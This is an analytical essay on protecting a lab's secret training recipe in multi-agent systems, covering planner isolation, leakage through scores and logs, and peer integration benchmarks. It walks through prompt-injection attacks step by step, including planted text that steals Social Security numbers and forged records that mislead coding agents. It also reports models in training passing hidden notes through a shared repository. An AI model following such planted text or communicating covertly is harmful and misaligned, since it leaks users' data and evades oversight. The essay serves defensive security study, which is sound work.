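A task is data-dependent if the steps it requires depend on what the data contains. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data-independent, because the same two steps work whatever the emails contain. "Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting" is data-dependent, because the next step depends on what the emails say. A planner that can only pass around labels for the emails, without reading them, can complete the first task but not the second.

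The FIDES paper tested three planners on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o without security rules, a planner that read every result completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four settings. A planner that saw only labels completed 47%, and FIDES, which could also question a quarantined model and open variables, completed 61%. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With security rules, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and today's models would presumably do better still. But the share of data-dependent tasks, which ranged from 5% in the office setting to 44% in banking, is the same for any model.

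CaMeL's design has greater drawbacks for agents that normally observe the results of their actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate desktop programs. The planner never sees the screen, so it must write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee. Plans averaged 3.7 branches for AgentDojo and 39.7 for desktop tasks, and about half of the steps in a plan never ran. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed while watching the screen, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

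Foerster and colleagues also found that results depended mainly on the quality of the planner, because better planners foresaw more situations. This suggests that the loss in performance will shrink as models improve, at least for tasks with familiar situations. A good planner can prepare for a web browser that may or may not show a cookie notice, but nobody can list in advance the reasons a new architecture might fail.

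*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that the two-model pattern would leave most uses of an email assistant unaffected, because the assistant should not take new instructions from untrusted data anyway. That seems right for email, but it doesn't apply to research, where results are supposed to change what the agents do next.

Isolation can also prevent simple comparisons. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) presents a web-browsing system whose planner decides about one page element at a time without seeing the text of the others, so it cannot compare values across elements. An orchestrator restricted in the same way could not choose the best of three schedules, although an ordinary program could if each schedule had a score.

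### Merging by score

In some research, a program can do the merging. It assembles a candidate, runs a test suite and returns a number. Anthropic's workflow documentation gives a simple software example in which agents keep fixing errors until an automatic check passes or two rounds bring no progress. Nobody has to read the repaired code to know whether it passed.

A program can even find some of the dependencies in a recipe. Suppose it tests the old and new schedules with the old and new architectures and gets these scores:

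| | Old schedule (S0) | New schedule (S3) |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture (A0) | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| New architecture (A2) | 71.0 | 73.1 |

The new schedule (S3) adds 2.1 points with the new architecture (A2) and subtracts 0.8 with the old one. The program can record that S3 belongs with A2 without knowing what either label stands for. An orchestrator that reads this record learns which labels go together, but that information would be useless to a thief who could not open the files behind them. Unlike full dependency notes, however, the record does not include the reason the two belong together.

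Scores also reveal something about the recipe. Costa and colleagues treat a yes/no answer as carrying one bit. By the same reasoning, n answers with k possible values each give an orchestrator at most n log₂ k bits. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits. Scores from the dozen training runs in the fictional laboratory could convey up to about 120 bits, enough to specify about 40 choices with eight options each.

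The real figure would be much lower, because scores are noisy and good candidates score similarly. Over a long project, though, the limit becomes too high to be very reassuring. Ten thousand runs could convey about 100,000 bits, or roughly 12,000 characters of plain text.

How useful those bits are depends on who chooses the experiments. If workers choose the settings and the orchestrator sees only labels, it learns from the scores how the labels rank. If the orchestrator chooses the settings, it learns something from every score about a setting it already knows. Suppose the best value of one setting is among 1,024 candidates, and each test shows whether to go higher or lower. The orchestrator can then find the value in ten tests without opening a handover. A laboratory that merges by score should therefore also restrict who designs the experiments, although this makes them harder to plan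 well.

Even without seeing scores, a planner or an observer can learn from which steps run. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of a plan that branches on the answer to a question about hidden notes. Tags protect the notes, but the choice of branch still reveals whether a hidden value is 1. Similarly, if a plan starts a large training run only when a small test succeeds, anyone who sees the large run start knows that the test succeeded.

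A score can also rise because the new data mixture happens to include questions from the test, so the model has already seen the answers. The program would choose that mixture, and so would an orchestrator that saw only labels and scores. Someone has to look at the data to find the mistake.

### Dr. Chen's request

The RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights describes a human version of this problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data's composition so she can decide which data to collect next.

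Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, she opens the training team's files. At ISL2, she can no longer open them, so she asks her manager, and the training team's leader sends a summary that answers her question but omits the recipe.

The next two levels formalize this exchange. At ISL3 the two teams have codenames, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data. A researcher authorized for ALPINE writes a summary that describes the effect of different data but leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, and monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer, and the copy has a hidden marker that would identify Dr. Chen as its recipient if it leaked.

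At ISL5 she doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through an administrative channel whose staff are cleared to see metadata, such as who is asking which compartment, but not technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it over on removable media.

The ISL5 staff coordinate work they cannot read, so the scenario is a fair human parallel to sealed references, but they do very little of what an orchestrator does. Dr. Chen has decided what to ask, the ALPINE researchers have decided what an adequate answer would be, and nobody expects the staff to suggest the next experiment. Their role is about the same as that of the controller in Willison's design.

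The sanitized summary also reveals more of the recipe than its name implies. It states how efficiency changes with the data, which is a dependency and would belong in the dependency notes of the five-part recipe. One such summary may be harmless, but an orchestrator that requested one from every compartment would collect a large share of the notes, and its requests would look much like the pattern that ISL3 monitoring is meant to catch.

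RAND wrote the scenario to illustrate its security levels, and nobody has tested how well Dr. Chen would choose data using only a summary. If the summary left out something important, she might not find out until the next model performed badly.

### When the planner must know why something failed

In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested how well a planner can change course with very little information. Their planner never sees what the other agents produce. When a step fails, the planner receives one or more of 13 fixed codes, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found". It can then make seven kinds of change, including running the step again, giving it to another agent or adding a new step. The failed agent also writes a progress report, but only that agent can read it, if it retries the step.

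Like CaMeL, Kaer is a defence against malicious instructions, but it is also close to what a laboratory would need for an ignorant planner. Mallick and colleagues created 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that appears only during the work, and ran each task five times without an attack. They compared Kaer with a version in which agents that fail explain the problem in their own words, and with Magentic-One, an ordinary orchestrator that reads every reply. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded with GPT-5.6 Sol.

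| What makes the task hard | Failure codes only | Written failure reports | Reads every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent or tool is unreliable | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| The necessary steps are unknown at the start | 44 | 64 | 80 |
| The location or form of the data is unknown | 55 | 60 | 100 |
| All tasks | 64.3 | 74.3 | 91.4 |

Codes were almost as good as full replies when a tool broke down, because the planner only had to try again or use something else. They were much worse when the solution depended on something an agent had seen along the way, such as where a data source was, because the code showed that the information was missing but not where to look for it.

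Switching from GPT-5.6 Terra to the stronger Sol did not help Kaer, which succeeded in about 65% of runs on both and solved the same eight tasks. The ordinary orchestrator improved from 78.6% on Terra to 91.4% on Sol. A more capable planner can make better use of the information it has, but it still can't act on facts that the system withholds from it.

Reading every reply helped on all three models, but written failure reports helped less consistently. They raised success by ten percentage points on Sol and on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but lowered it by almost six on Terra. One reason for the difference is that some failures produce no report. In a task about customer complaints, Kaer's first plan left out some of the sources, but every step reported success, so nothing prompted the planner to change it. The tests covered only 14 small office and programming tasks, so the exact percentages would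 not carry over to training research, though the reason for the difference probably would.

Suppose the run that combines schedule S3 with architecture A2 fails. If a machine ran out of memory, an error code is enough for the orchestrator to restart the run elsewhere. But the schedule may rely on a stabilizing layer that the new architecture no longer has. Someone then has to know what is in both handovers to decide sensibly whether to restore the layer, look for a gentler schedule or give up on the combination.

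This could be an instance the orchestrator starts for that one problem. It would read the two handovers, choose a remedy and write a sealed brief for the next worker. Data, architecture, schedule and post-training form six pairs. If the dependency notes divide evenly among them, each instance would hold two parts of the recipe and a sixth of the notes, about 43% of the whole. A problem involving three parts would raise this to 70%. Both figures are well below 100%, but the orchestrator would give up some of its job, because the instance that diagnoses the failure would also decide what happens next.

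The original argument is therefore stronger for some kinds of research than for others. In a fixed pipeline, such as retraining an existing model on new data every few months, the laboratory knows the steps and the test for success in advance. In open-ended research, the steps depend on the results.

| Claim | Fixed pipeline | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work requires knowing the goal and its parts | True for whoever designs the pipeline, but not for the agent that runs it | True, and each new round requires more detail |
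| Merging requires reading the results | False if the test measures what matters | True whenever a score could mislead or needs an explanation |
| Planning and merging must inform each other | False, except for simple retries | True, and failure codes are often too little |
| One agent must do all of this in one context | False | False, though dividing the job has a cost |

A program with sealed references can coordinate a fixed pipeline, so no agent needs the full recipe. In open-ended research, some agent or person has to read about each group of parts that affect one another, but different agents or people can cover different groups.

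## How an orchestrator's knowledge can leak

A recipe in an orchestrator's context does no harm until it reaches an outsider. But an outsider who wants the recipe has good reason to target the orchestrator rather than a worker.

### Why the orchestrator is the richer target

An orchestrator that has read all 64 handovers can give away far more than any worker can.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as one in which only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system and each worker is unaware that the others exist. A hijacked orchestrator would therefore know which workers to ask for the missing parts, while a hijacked worker would not. The workers would probably answer, since answering the orchestrator is their job.

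An orchestrator without an email tool can also leak information by instructing an agent that has one. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more data than its current request involves. An orchestrator's permissions are likely to be the broadest, because its task involves every part of the work.

The arrangement of the agents is also worth stealing. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked 810 synthetic multi-agent applications using only their public interfaces. They extracted the agents' instructions with an average success rate of 87% and the systems' architecture with a rate of 92%.

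The routes by which an orchestrator's knowledge can get out differ mainly in what an attacker needs.

| Route | What happens | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | A worker passes on text that makes the orchestrator act for an outsider | A place to put text where a worker will read it |
| Stored copies | Someone reads saved transcripts, plans or logs | Access to the storage |
| People and services | An administrator, a supplier or a hijacked account reads the context or the copies | A real or stolen login |
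| The model's own disclosure | The orchestrator puts more in a message than the recipient needs | Nothing, except a way to see the message |

### Hostile text that arrives through a worker

Naik and colleagues built a small office system to test the first route. An orchestrator directed a database agent, which looked up employee records, and a notification agent, which sent emails. The records were split between a public table and a private one that included Social Security numbers. If the user had no right to see the private table, the database agent could not read it or find out that it existed, so a thief without that right could not get the private records by asking the system directly.

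The thief in the experiment planted text in the public table instead and waited:

1. A user with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent comes across the planted text while looking for the answer. It follows the instructions there and, with this user's permissions, retrieves the private numbers.
3. It passes the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a request to send them on.
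4. The orchestrator tells the notification agent to email them to the thief.

The access controls did their job throughout, because the user was entitled to everything that the database agent read.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten such texts, each in two versions, only one of which relied on knowing the database's structure. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a theft only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. The table gives the average number of questions per successful theft, as a range over the three database sizes.

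| Model for all agents | Thief knows the database's structure | Thief does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

So four of the five models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Naik and colleagues calculate that, in regular use, even a success rate of one in 500 could leak the data of a 100-person company within five days.

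Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious, but it did worse in two variations. In the first, Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator, with GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, and a theft succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instructions, so the orchestrator saw no direct sign of an attack. In the second, the system had no notification agent, and the thief tried to get the private data copied into the public table. This worked on Sonnet 4 once in every 78 to 500 questions, but never when Sonnet 4 ran the database agent alone, without an orchestrator.

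In the fictional laboratory, hostile text could arrive in a web page, a public dataset or open-source code that a worker downloads. The orchestrator already has the secrets in its context, so the thief would not need anyone to fetch them. Stealing them would still be harder if none of the agents could send anything outside.

### Newer models

The models in *OMNI-LEAK* date from 2025. Newer ones are better at refusing planted instructions, but they are not immune to hostile text. In a test described in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), instructions passed from one agent to another in a six-agent system succeeded 31% of the time. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (November 2026), Wang and Mannby tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Explicit instructions failed everywhere they tried them, but forged records, which stated something false without giving orders, often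 succeeded.

Wang and Mannby asked each system about 180 invented facts. For each fact, a store of files held the genuine record and one or more forgeries. Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and the cheaper readers were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of each system's 180 answers matched a forgery.

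| Tool and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model reads them | Another instance of the orchestrator's model reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, one forged expert note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged expert note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

With the five forged documents, Opus 5 noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96, so in the others Opus 5 never learned of the flaw.

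Some forgeries can mislead strong readers. A forged correction notice with two flaws misled Opus 5 on 31 of 180 facts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 172, even when they read the files themselves. With the flaws removed, the notice misled Opus 5 on 175 facts and Sol on all 180.

Wang and Mannby measured false answers rather than leaks, but false information could also cause a leak. For example, a forged record could list an outsider's server as approved storage, and the orchestrator could then save its plan there. Nobody seems to have tested this on current models, so the rates in *OMNI-LEAK* probably overstate the danger from crude instructions and are little help in estimating how often a plausible lie would work.

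### Disclosure without an attacker

An orchestrator can also tell a worker too much because it misjudges what the worker needs. The *PerspectiveGap* benchmark (2026) tests whether a model that plans for a team can give each role the information it needs and nothing else. GPT-5.5 rarely gave a role a deliberately irrelevant item (2.3%), but its overall leakage, which counts everything a role did not need, was 49.1%. The average overall leakage for 33 models was 217.9%. A figure above 100% presumably means roles received more unnecessary items than necessary ones.

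The excess information usually stays inside the system, where nobody looks for it. In the *AgentLeak* tests, final outputs disclosed private data in 27.2% of cases, shared memory in 46.7% and messages between agents in 68.8%. *AgentLeak* gives the example of a scheduling agent that sent the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but had passed the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The tests used GPT-4o-era models, and current ones may leak less.

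The software around the model also affects how much leaks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compares eight orchestration frameworks, the programs that start agents and carry their messages, using the same open model, prompts and tools in each. The frameworks still fell into two distinct groups by leak rate. Some agents had low leak rates only because they passed on wrong values.

In the fictional laboratory, the orchestrator writes 64 briefs in every round. A brief that tells a schedule worker that a new architecture is unstable is useful, but one that also includes its layout exposes the worker to two parts of the recipe instead of one. Sixteen such briefs would create sixteen new places from which both parts could leak.

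### Stored copies

An instance's context normally lasts only as long as its task, but the software around it may keep the transcript for months. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that stored traces from many agents can reveal how a system is organized and everything that passes through it, which would let an attacker reconstruct the whole workflow.

A log can contain the whole recipe even when no agent does. If the laboratory used sealed references, the orchestrator would see only the labels S3 and A2. But the instances that opened those files would still leave transcripts, and a central log of them all would contain every part. An intruder who could read that log would have no reason to attack an agent.

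A laboratory needs logs to find errors and misbehaviour, so keeping none would be a poor solution. Anthropic's second monitoring system, for instance, reviews finished transcripts. A laboratory could encrypt each compartment's logs with a different key and give each monitor only one key, but then no single monitor could notice an agent that was collecting a little information from every compartment.

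### Entry through other companies' software

System administrators, cloud providers and suppliers of ordinary office software can read an orchestrator's data. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that the software suppliers deserve more attention than they may get.

In October, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems by exploiting flaws in third-party software. The agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Anthropic said the same researchers had earlier tried for several days to breach its own software directly but failed. It confirmed that they had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records.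 It said they did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights.

The incident is therefore not an example of a stolen recipe. But attempts to get in directly failed for days, while going through a supplier worked within hours. A laboratory that guards its orchestrator well but connects it to an ordinary messaging service could be exposed in the same way. Meeting transcripts and chat messages are also likely places to find the small, valuable ideas that RAND's workshop participants thought could leak in casual conversation.

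The other intrusion, at OpenAI, began similarly. Researchers at the startup Hacktron AI started from a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum, and reached several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Сизов (2026) in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reported in September that they retrieved information from one account about where OpenAI kept its source code. They went from first discovery to OpenAI's code repositories in less than 72 hours. Both startups were testing under programs that pay outsiders to find flaws, but a hostile group could have used the same routes without reporting them.

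### Breaches that reach many instances at once

Separate contexts protect a recipe only if an intruder has to breach them separately. Several things that instances share can lead to a common-cause compromise, the term c in the loss formulas.

Whoever controls the hosting platform can read the memory of every agent running on it, regardless of what each agent has permission to open. An administrator's stolen password could expose all 65 agents in the fictional laboratory at once, and so could a central log.

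A shared file store can also connect contexts that a laboratory meant to keep separate, even without an intruder. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, in May 2026, during training on tasks that should have been impossible, a model started multiple agents that left notes for one another in a repository. Each agent had its own context, but any agent could learn what another had written down. If workers on the data mixture and the schedule can both write to one folder, the boundary between them depends on their choosing not to share information through it.

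A thief who copies the shared weights does not get the instances' contexts. The larger problem is that instances of the same model share its weaknesses, so a text that misleads one worker has a similar chance of misleading each of the others.

The workers do not necessarily all fail on the same text, though. In Wang and Mannby's test with five forged documents, Haiku gave the forger's answer on 136 facts when it worked alone. When Haiku read the same files for an orchestrator, the system failed on 57 of those 136, almost exactly the number expected by chance. In Codex, the overlap was somewhat larger than expected by chance.

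Partly independent failures offer little protection if an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a planted text works once in 500 attempts, the rate for o4-mini with the smallest database. If 64 workers each read it once, the chance that it works on at least one of them is about 12%.

A laboratory that wants independent compartments would therefore have to separate much more than contexts. Each compartment would need its own storage, encryption keys and administrators, and perhaps its own model and supplier. This may be practical for a handful of integrators, but it is hardly practical for 64 workers.

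### Guarding one orchestrator well

A laboratory might prefer to keep one orchestrator and guard it thoroughly, because every additional integrator is another context to protect. The case for using a single orchestrator is better than the phrase "single point of exposure" suggests.

The orchestrator holds the full recipe, while each of the six instances described earlier that diagnose problems between two parts holds about 43% of it. Two of these instances with no part in common together hold 87%, which includes all four parts and a third of the dependency notes. The table leaves out the workers and uses invented probabilities of a breach. The last column adds a common cause of breaches with a probability of 0.5%.

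| Who integrates | Chance that anything leaks | Average share lost | Chance of losing 87% or more | The same, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator, 1% risk | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| One better-guarded orchestrator, 0.1% risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Six integrators, 1% risk each | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.03% | 0.53% |

If six integrators are each protected as well as a single orchestrator, a nearly complete loss is much rarer, but something leaks almost six times as often. The average loss is also larger because the integrators' knowledge overlaps. If the laboratory can cut the orchestrator's own risk to a tenth, and a common cause threatens both arrangements, the chance of a nearly complete loss is almost the same for both. Using six integrators then leads to many more partial leaks for very little benefit.

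It is less clear whether a laboratory can guard one instance ten times better than six. Isolation and access rules are software and are easy to copy to five more machines, but human attention is scarce. Naik and colleagues recommend filtering every message between agents and immediately alerting a person to anything suspicious. A single orchestrator helps with this because every message passes through it. One reviewer who sees all the messages could notice a pattern that six reviewers with partial views would miss, but would also learn most of the recipe.

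*AgentLeak* offers some support for giving all the work to a single agent. A single agent disclosed private data in 43.2% of its final outputs, more than a team did, but counting messages and shared memory as well raised the team's total to 68.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the single agent because it had no other agents to leak to.

In Wang and Mannby's results, the expert note and the five documents almost never misled Opus 5 when it read them itself, but did so much more often when Haiku read them. A second instance of Opus 5 did as well as the first when it was the reader. A laboratory could therefore get the same protection by using strong models for all the agents that read outside text, without giving any of them the whole recipe. If the orchestrator read the workers' source files itself, it would have even more secrets in its context, along with any hostile text in the files.

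An orchestrator is also hard to isolate. Anthropic could keep a file of weights on a server that almost nothing leaves, but an orchestrator might have to send out 64 briefs per round to do its job, and each one could leak information. Good protection would start with short briefs in a fixed format, no agents with internet access, and a final document that goes only to the researcher. Concentrating protection on the orchestrator makes more sense when the work requires fewer outgoing messages, so it suits a fixed pipeline better than open-ended research.

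The value of a partial recipe matters just as much. If a rival could profit from the data mixture alone, the laboratory should worry most about the chance that anything leaks, and one well-guarded orchestrator is the better choice. If the parts are worth little without the dependency notes, dispersing them is better, provided the integrators really are on separate systems. Dispersal also reduces the risk from insiders, which the table leaves out. The administrators of a single guarded system could copy the whole recipe, and stronger protection against outsiders would not stop them.

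## What is lost when no agent sees the whole

A laboratory that does not want to guard one fully informed orchestrator could have no orchestrator. In integration by peers, each agent holds part of the information, no agent is responsible for merging it, and the group must reach the answer by exchanging messages. In the fictional laboratory, four agents might each know the results for one part of the training method and message one another until they agreed on a recipe.

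Integration by peers removes the integrator entirely, while partial remedies such as multi-level hierarchies, rotating integrators and human-held integration all keep one in some form. Keeping one increases exposure, slows the work, or both, so these remedies are worthwhile only if they do better than a group with no integrator. Nobody has measured how peers perform on a secret recipe, but there are now several careful measurements of their performance on puzzles and benchmarks.

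### Facts that only help together

Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s with tasks called hidden profiles. All members receive some facts in common, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives a fact that nobody else has, and the right answer becomes clear only when the group combines these private facts. The members do not know which of their facts are private. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the method into HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models.

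In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village.

| Who knows it | Facts |
|---|---|
| All four agents | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
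| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

North Hill is the correct choice, but the shared facts make it look like the worst one. Agents 1 and 2 hold facts that together mean the bridge will flood, and agents 3 and 4 hold facts that together mean the tunnel is blocked. The driveway to North Hill is still open. No single private fact rules out a destination.

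On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it. When each agent had all the facts from the start, they chose correctly 73.3% of the time. People have the same weakness in a milder form. When Li and colleagues gave the same tasks to 96 people in groups of four, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

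The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if agents with all the facts solved it at least 80% of the time and agents with only their own facts solved it at most 20% of the time. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and about 98% with all the facts. A model's accuracy with all the facts did not reliably predict the accuracy of its groups.

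A group could fail because its members do not mention the important facts or because they cannot combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the discussion rules on 18 of the tasks.

| Rule of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agents discuss freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents follow a structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
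| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts almost perfectly once they saw them, so they failed because they didn't share enough of them. In free discussion, agents were told to reply in one or two sentences, which may have encouraged them to leave facts out. But a direct instruction to share everything raised GPT-4.1 only to 46.7% on the three original tasks. Larger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although groups of seven had only five tasks.

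In each of the structured protocol's two rounds, every agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. The protocol closed most of the gap even though it never tells the agents that they hold different facts.

### Steering the discussion

A follow-up, *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, August 2026), does better by adapting the discussion as it goes. Before each message, a controller decides what kind of message the group needs and which agent should send it. It can have an agent challenge the favourite answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence, or ask an agent that has said little so far to share what it knows. The simplest version applies fixed rules to six numbers, such as how much the agents disagree and whether the last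 message added evidence.

Across 12 models, this version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents took turns. On 11 of the 12, the best version of the controller matched or beat agents that had all the facts and voted without discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% when its agents took turns, 95.4% with full information and 100% with the rule-based controller. The comparison with full information somewhat favors the controlled groups, which used far more computing, partly because the controller tries out each possible kind of message before choosing one.

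*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by comparing groups with independent agents that had the same budget of generated text. Two protocols in which Qwen3.8-27B agents passed on their private facts answered 88% and 96% of HiddenBench questions correctly. With matching budgets, the chance that at least one independent agent was right was 69% and 65%, respectively. The groups therefore gained from moving information between agents, not from extra attempts.

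On small problems, a group of peers can now do almost as well as a single informed agent if someone designs the discussion well.

### What successful groups give away

These groups succeed by sharing their facts, which exposes the full set to more agents than using an orchestrator would. In the evacuation task, each of the four agents starts with one of the four private facts. If they all state their facts openly, all four agents end up with the full set, whereas only the orchestrator would have held it otherwise.

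Consilience has the same drawback. Its rule-based controller needs only six numbers, so it resembles a coordinator that works with sealed references. But a language model has to read the messages to calculate some of those numbers, and every message goes into a transcript that all the agents can read.

Concentrated exposure can also return without anyone planning it. In another experiment by He and colleagues, each agent could read one message and could transfer this allowance to another agent. Identical agents pooled their allowances and formed hubs, which were agents that could read every fact, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. If a laboratory removed its orchestrator and let agents arrange their own communication, the agents might create a new one. He and colleagues could prevent a single hub by capping how much any agent could read, and the group then had to pass information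 through relays. A laboratory would need to enforce a similar cap in software.

The evacuation task has a solution that reveals less. Agents 1 and 2 could talk privately and announce only that the group cannot reach West City, and Agents 3 and 4 could do the same for East Town. All four could then choose North Hill, and none would know more than two of the four private facts. Li and colleagues did not test this arrangement. But someone would have to pair the agents correctly before anyone had seen the facts. A planner that knew only the topics might guess that a river and a dam belong together, but it would have less reason to connect a truck with a fire.

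Another way to reveal less is to send a summary instead of the facts. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, explain when that works. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates achieves nothing, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. Chu and Shen measure the loss as

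Δ = I(Y; U | S, P)

where Y is the answer, U the private facts, S the shared facts and P the agents' exact probability estimates. It is the information about the answer that remains in the facts after everyone has seen the estimates. For the connectors the loss is one bit, the difference between a coin toss and certainty. It is zero for several sensors that observe the same machine with independent errors, because a formula can then combine their estimates perfectly.

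The prediction held up in tests on 60 cases in which an order had to match a product's specifications. Pooled estimates gave 44 correct answers with each of three models, while forwarding the specifications to a reader gave 60.

A schedule that relies on a stabilizing layer is like a connector. If the schedule agent reports only its confidence in the schedule, no one can tell whether the new architecture will support it. One sentence saying that the schedule needs the layer would be enough, and would reveal little else. Such disclosures are easier to keep small when one agent first asks for what it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of 16 or 64 entries. When the first agent sent the code, the second could reply with the one relevant entry, and the group was right in all 100 cases. When the second agent had to send as much of the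 manual as fit in 64 tokens, without knowing the code, the group was right in 74.

A question also reveals what the asker is working on. An agent can ask only if it suspects there is something to learn, and the HiddenBench agents mostly didn't suspect this.

### Why a maximum is easier to merge than a sorted list

HiddenBench varies who knows what, but its answers all have the same simple form. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, varied how much communication the answer requires. They split the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents and grouped the tasks into three levels:

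- At Level I, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others, as when a group looks for the largest number.
- At Level II, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours, as in a running total that passes down a line.
- At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, as when a group sorts one long list.

With six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three models, this came to 1,620 experiments. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate, at 36.9%. It scored 62.0% at Level I, 35.1% at Level II and 11.7% at Level III. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

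A maximum is easy to merge because of a simple property:

max(A ∪ B) = max(max A, max B)

Suppose ten agents hold 100 numbers each and need to find the largest. Nine of them can send their largest number to the tenth, which compares those with its own and doesn't need to read the other 891. Sorting requires more communication, because an agent cannot place even its smallest number in the final order without knowing how many smaller numbers the others have. A standard method is to divide the range into ten intervals and send each agent all the numbers in one interval. If the numbers start out in random places, about 900 of the 1,000 have to move. DeepSeek succeeded on 93.3% of its attempts to find a maximum and 24.4% of its attempts to sort.

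Hard merging does not necessarily require full exposure, though. With the interval method, each agent ends up with about a tenth of the list. Silo-Bench's scoring doesn't allow this, because every agent must submit the complete sorted list. A laboratory could accept a divided answer if the software that runs the training job collected the pieces.

Liu and colleagues also gave one agent all the data to see how much of the failure came from dividing it. The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives the single agent's success rate, followed by the team's.

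| Team size | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0% |

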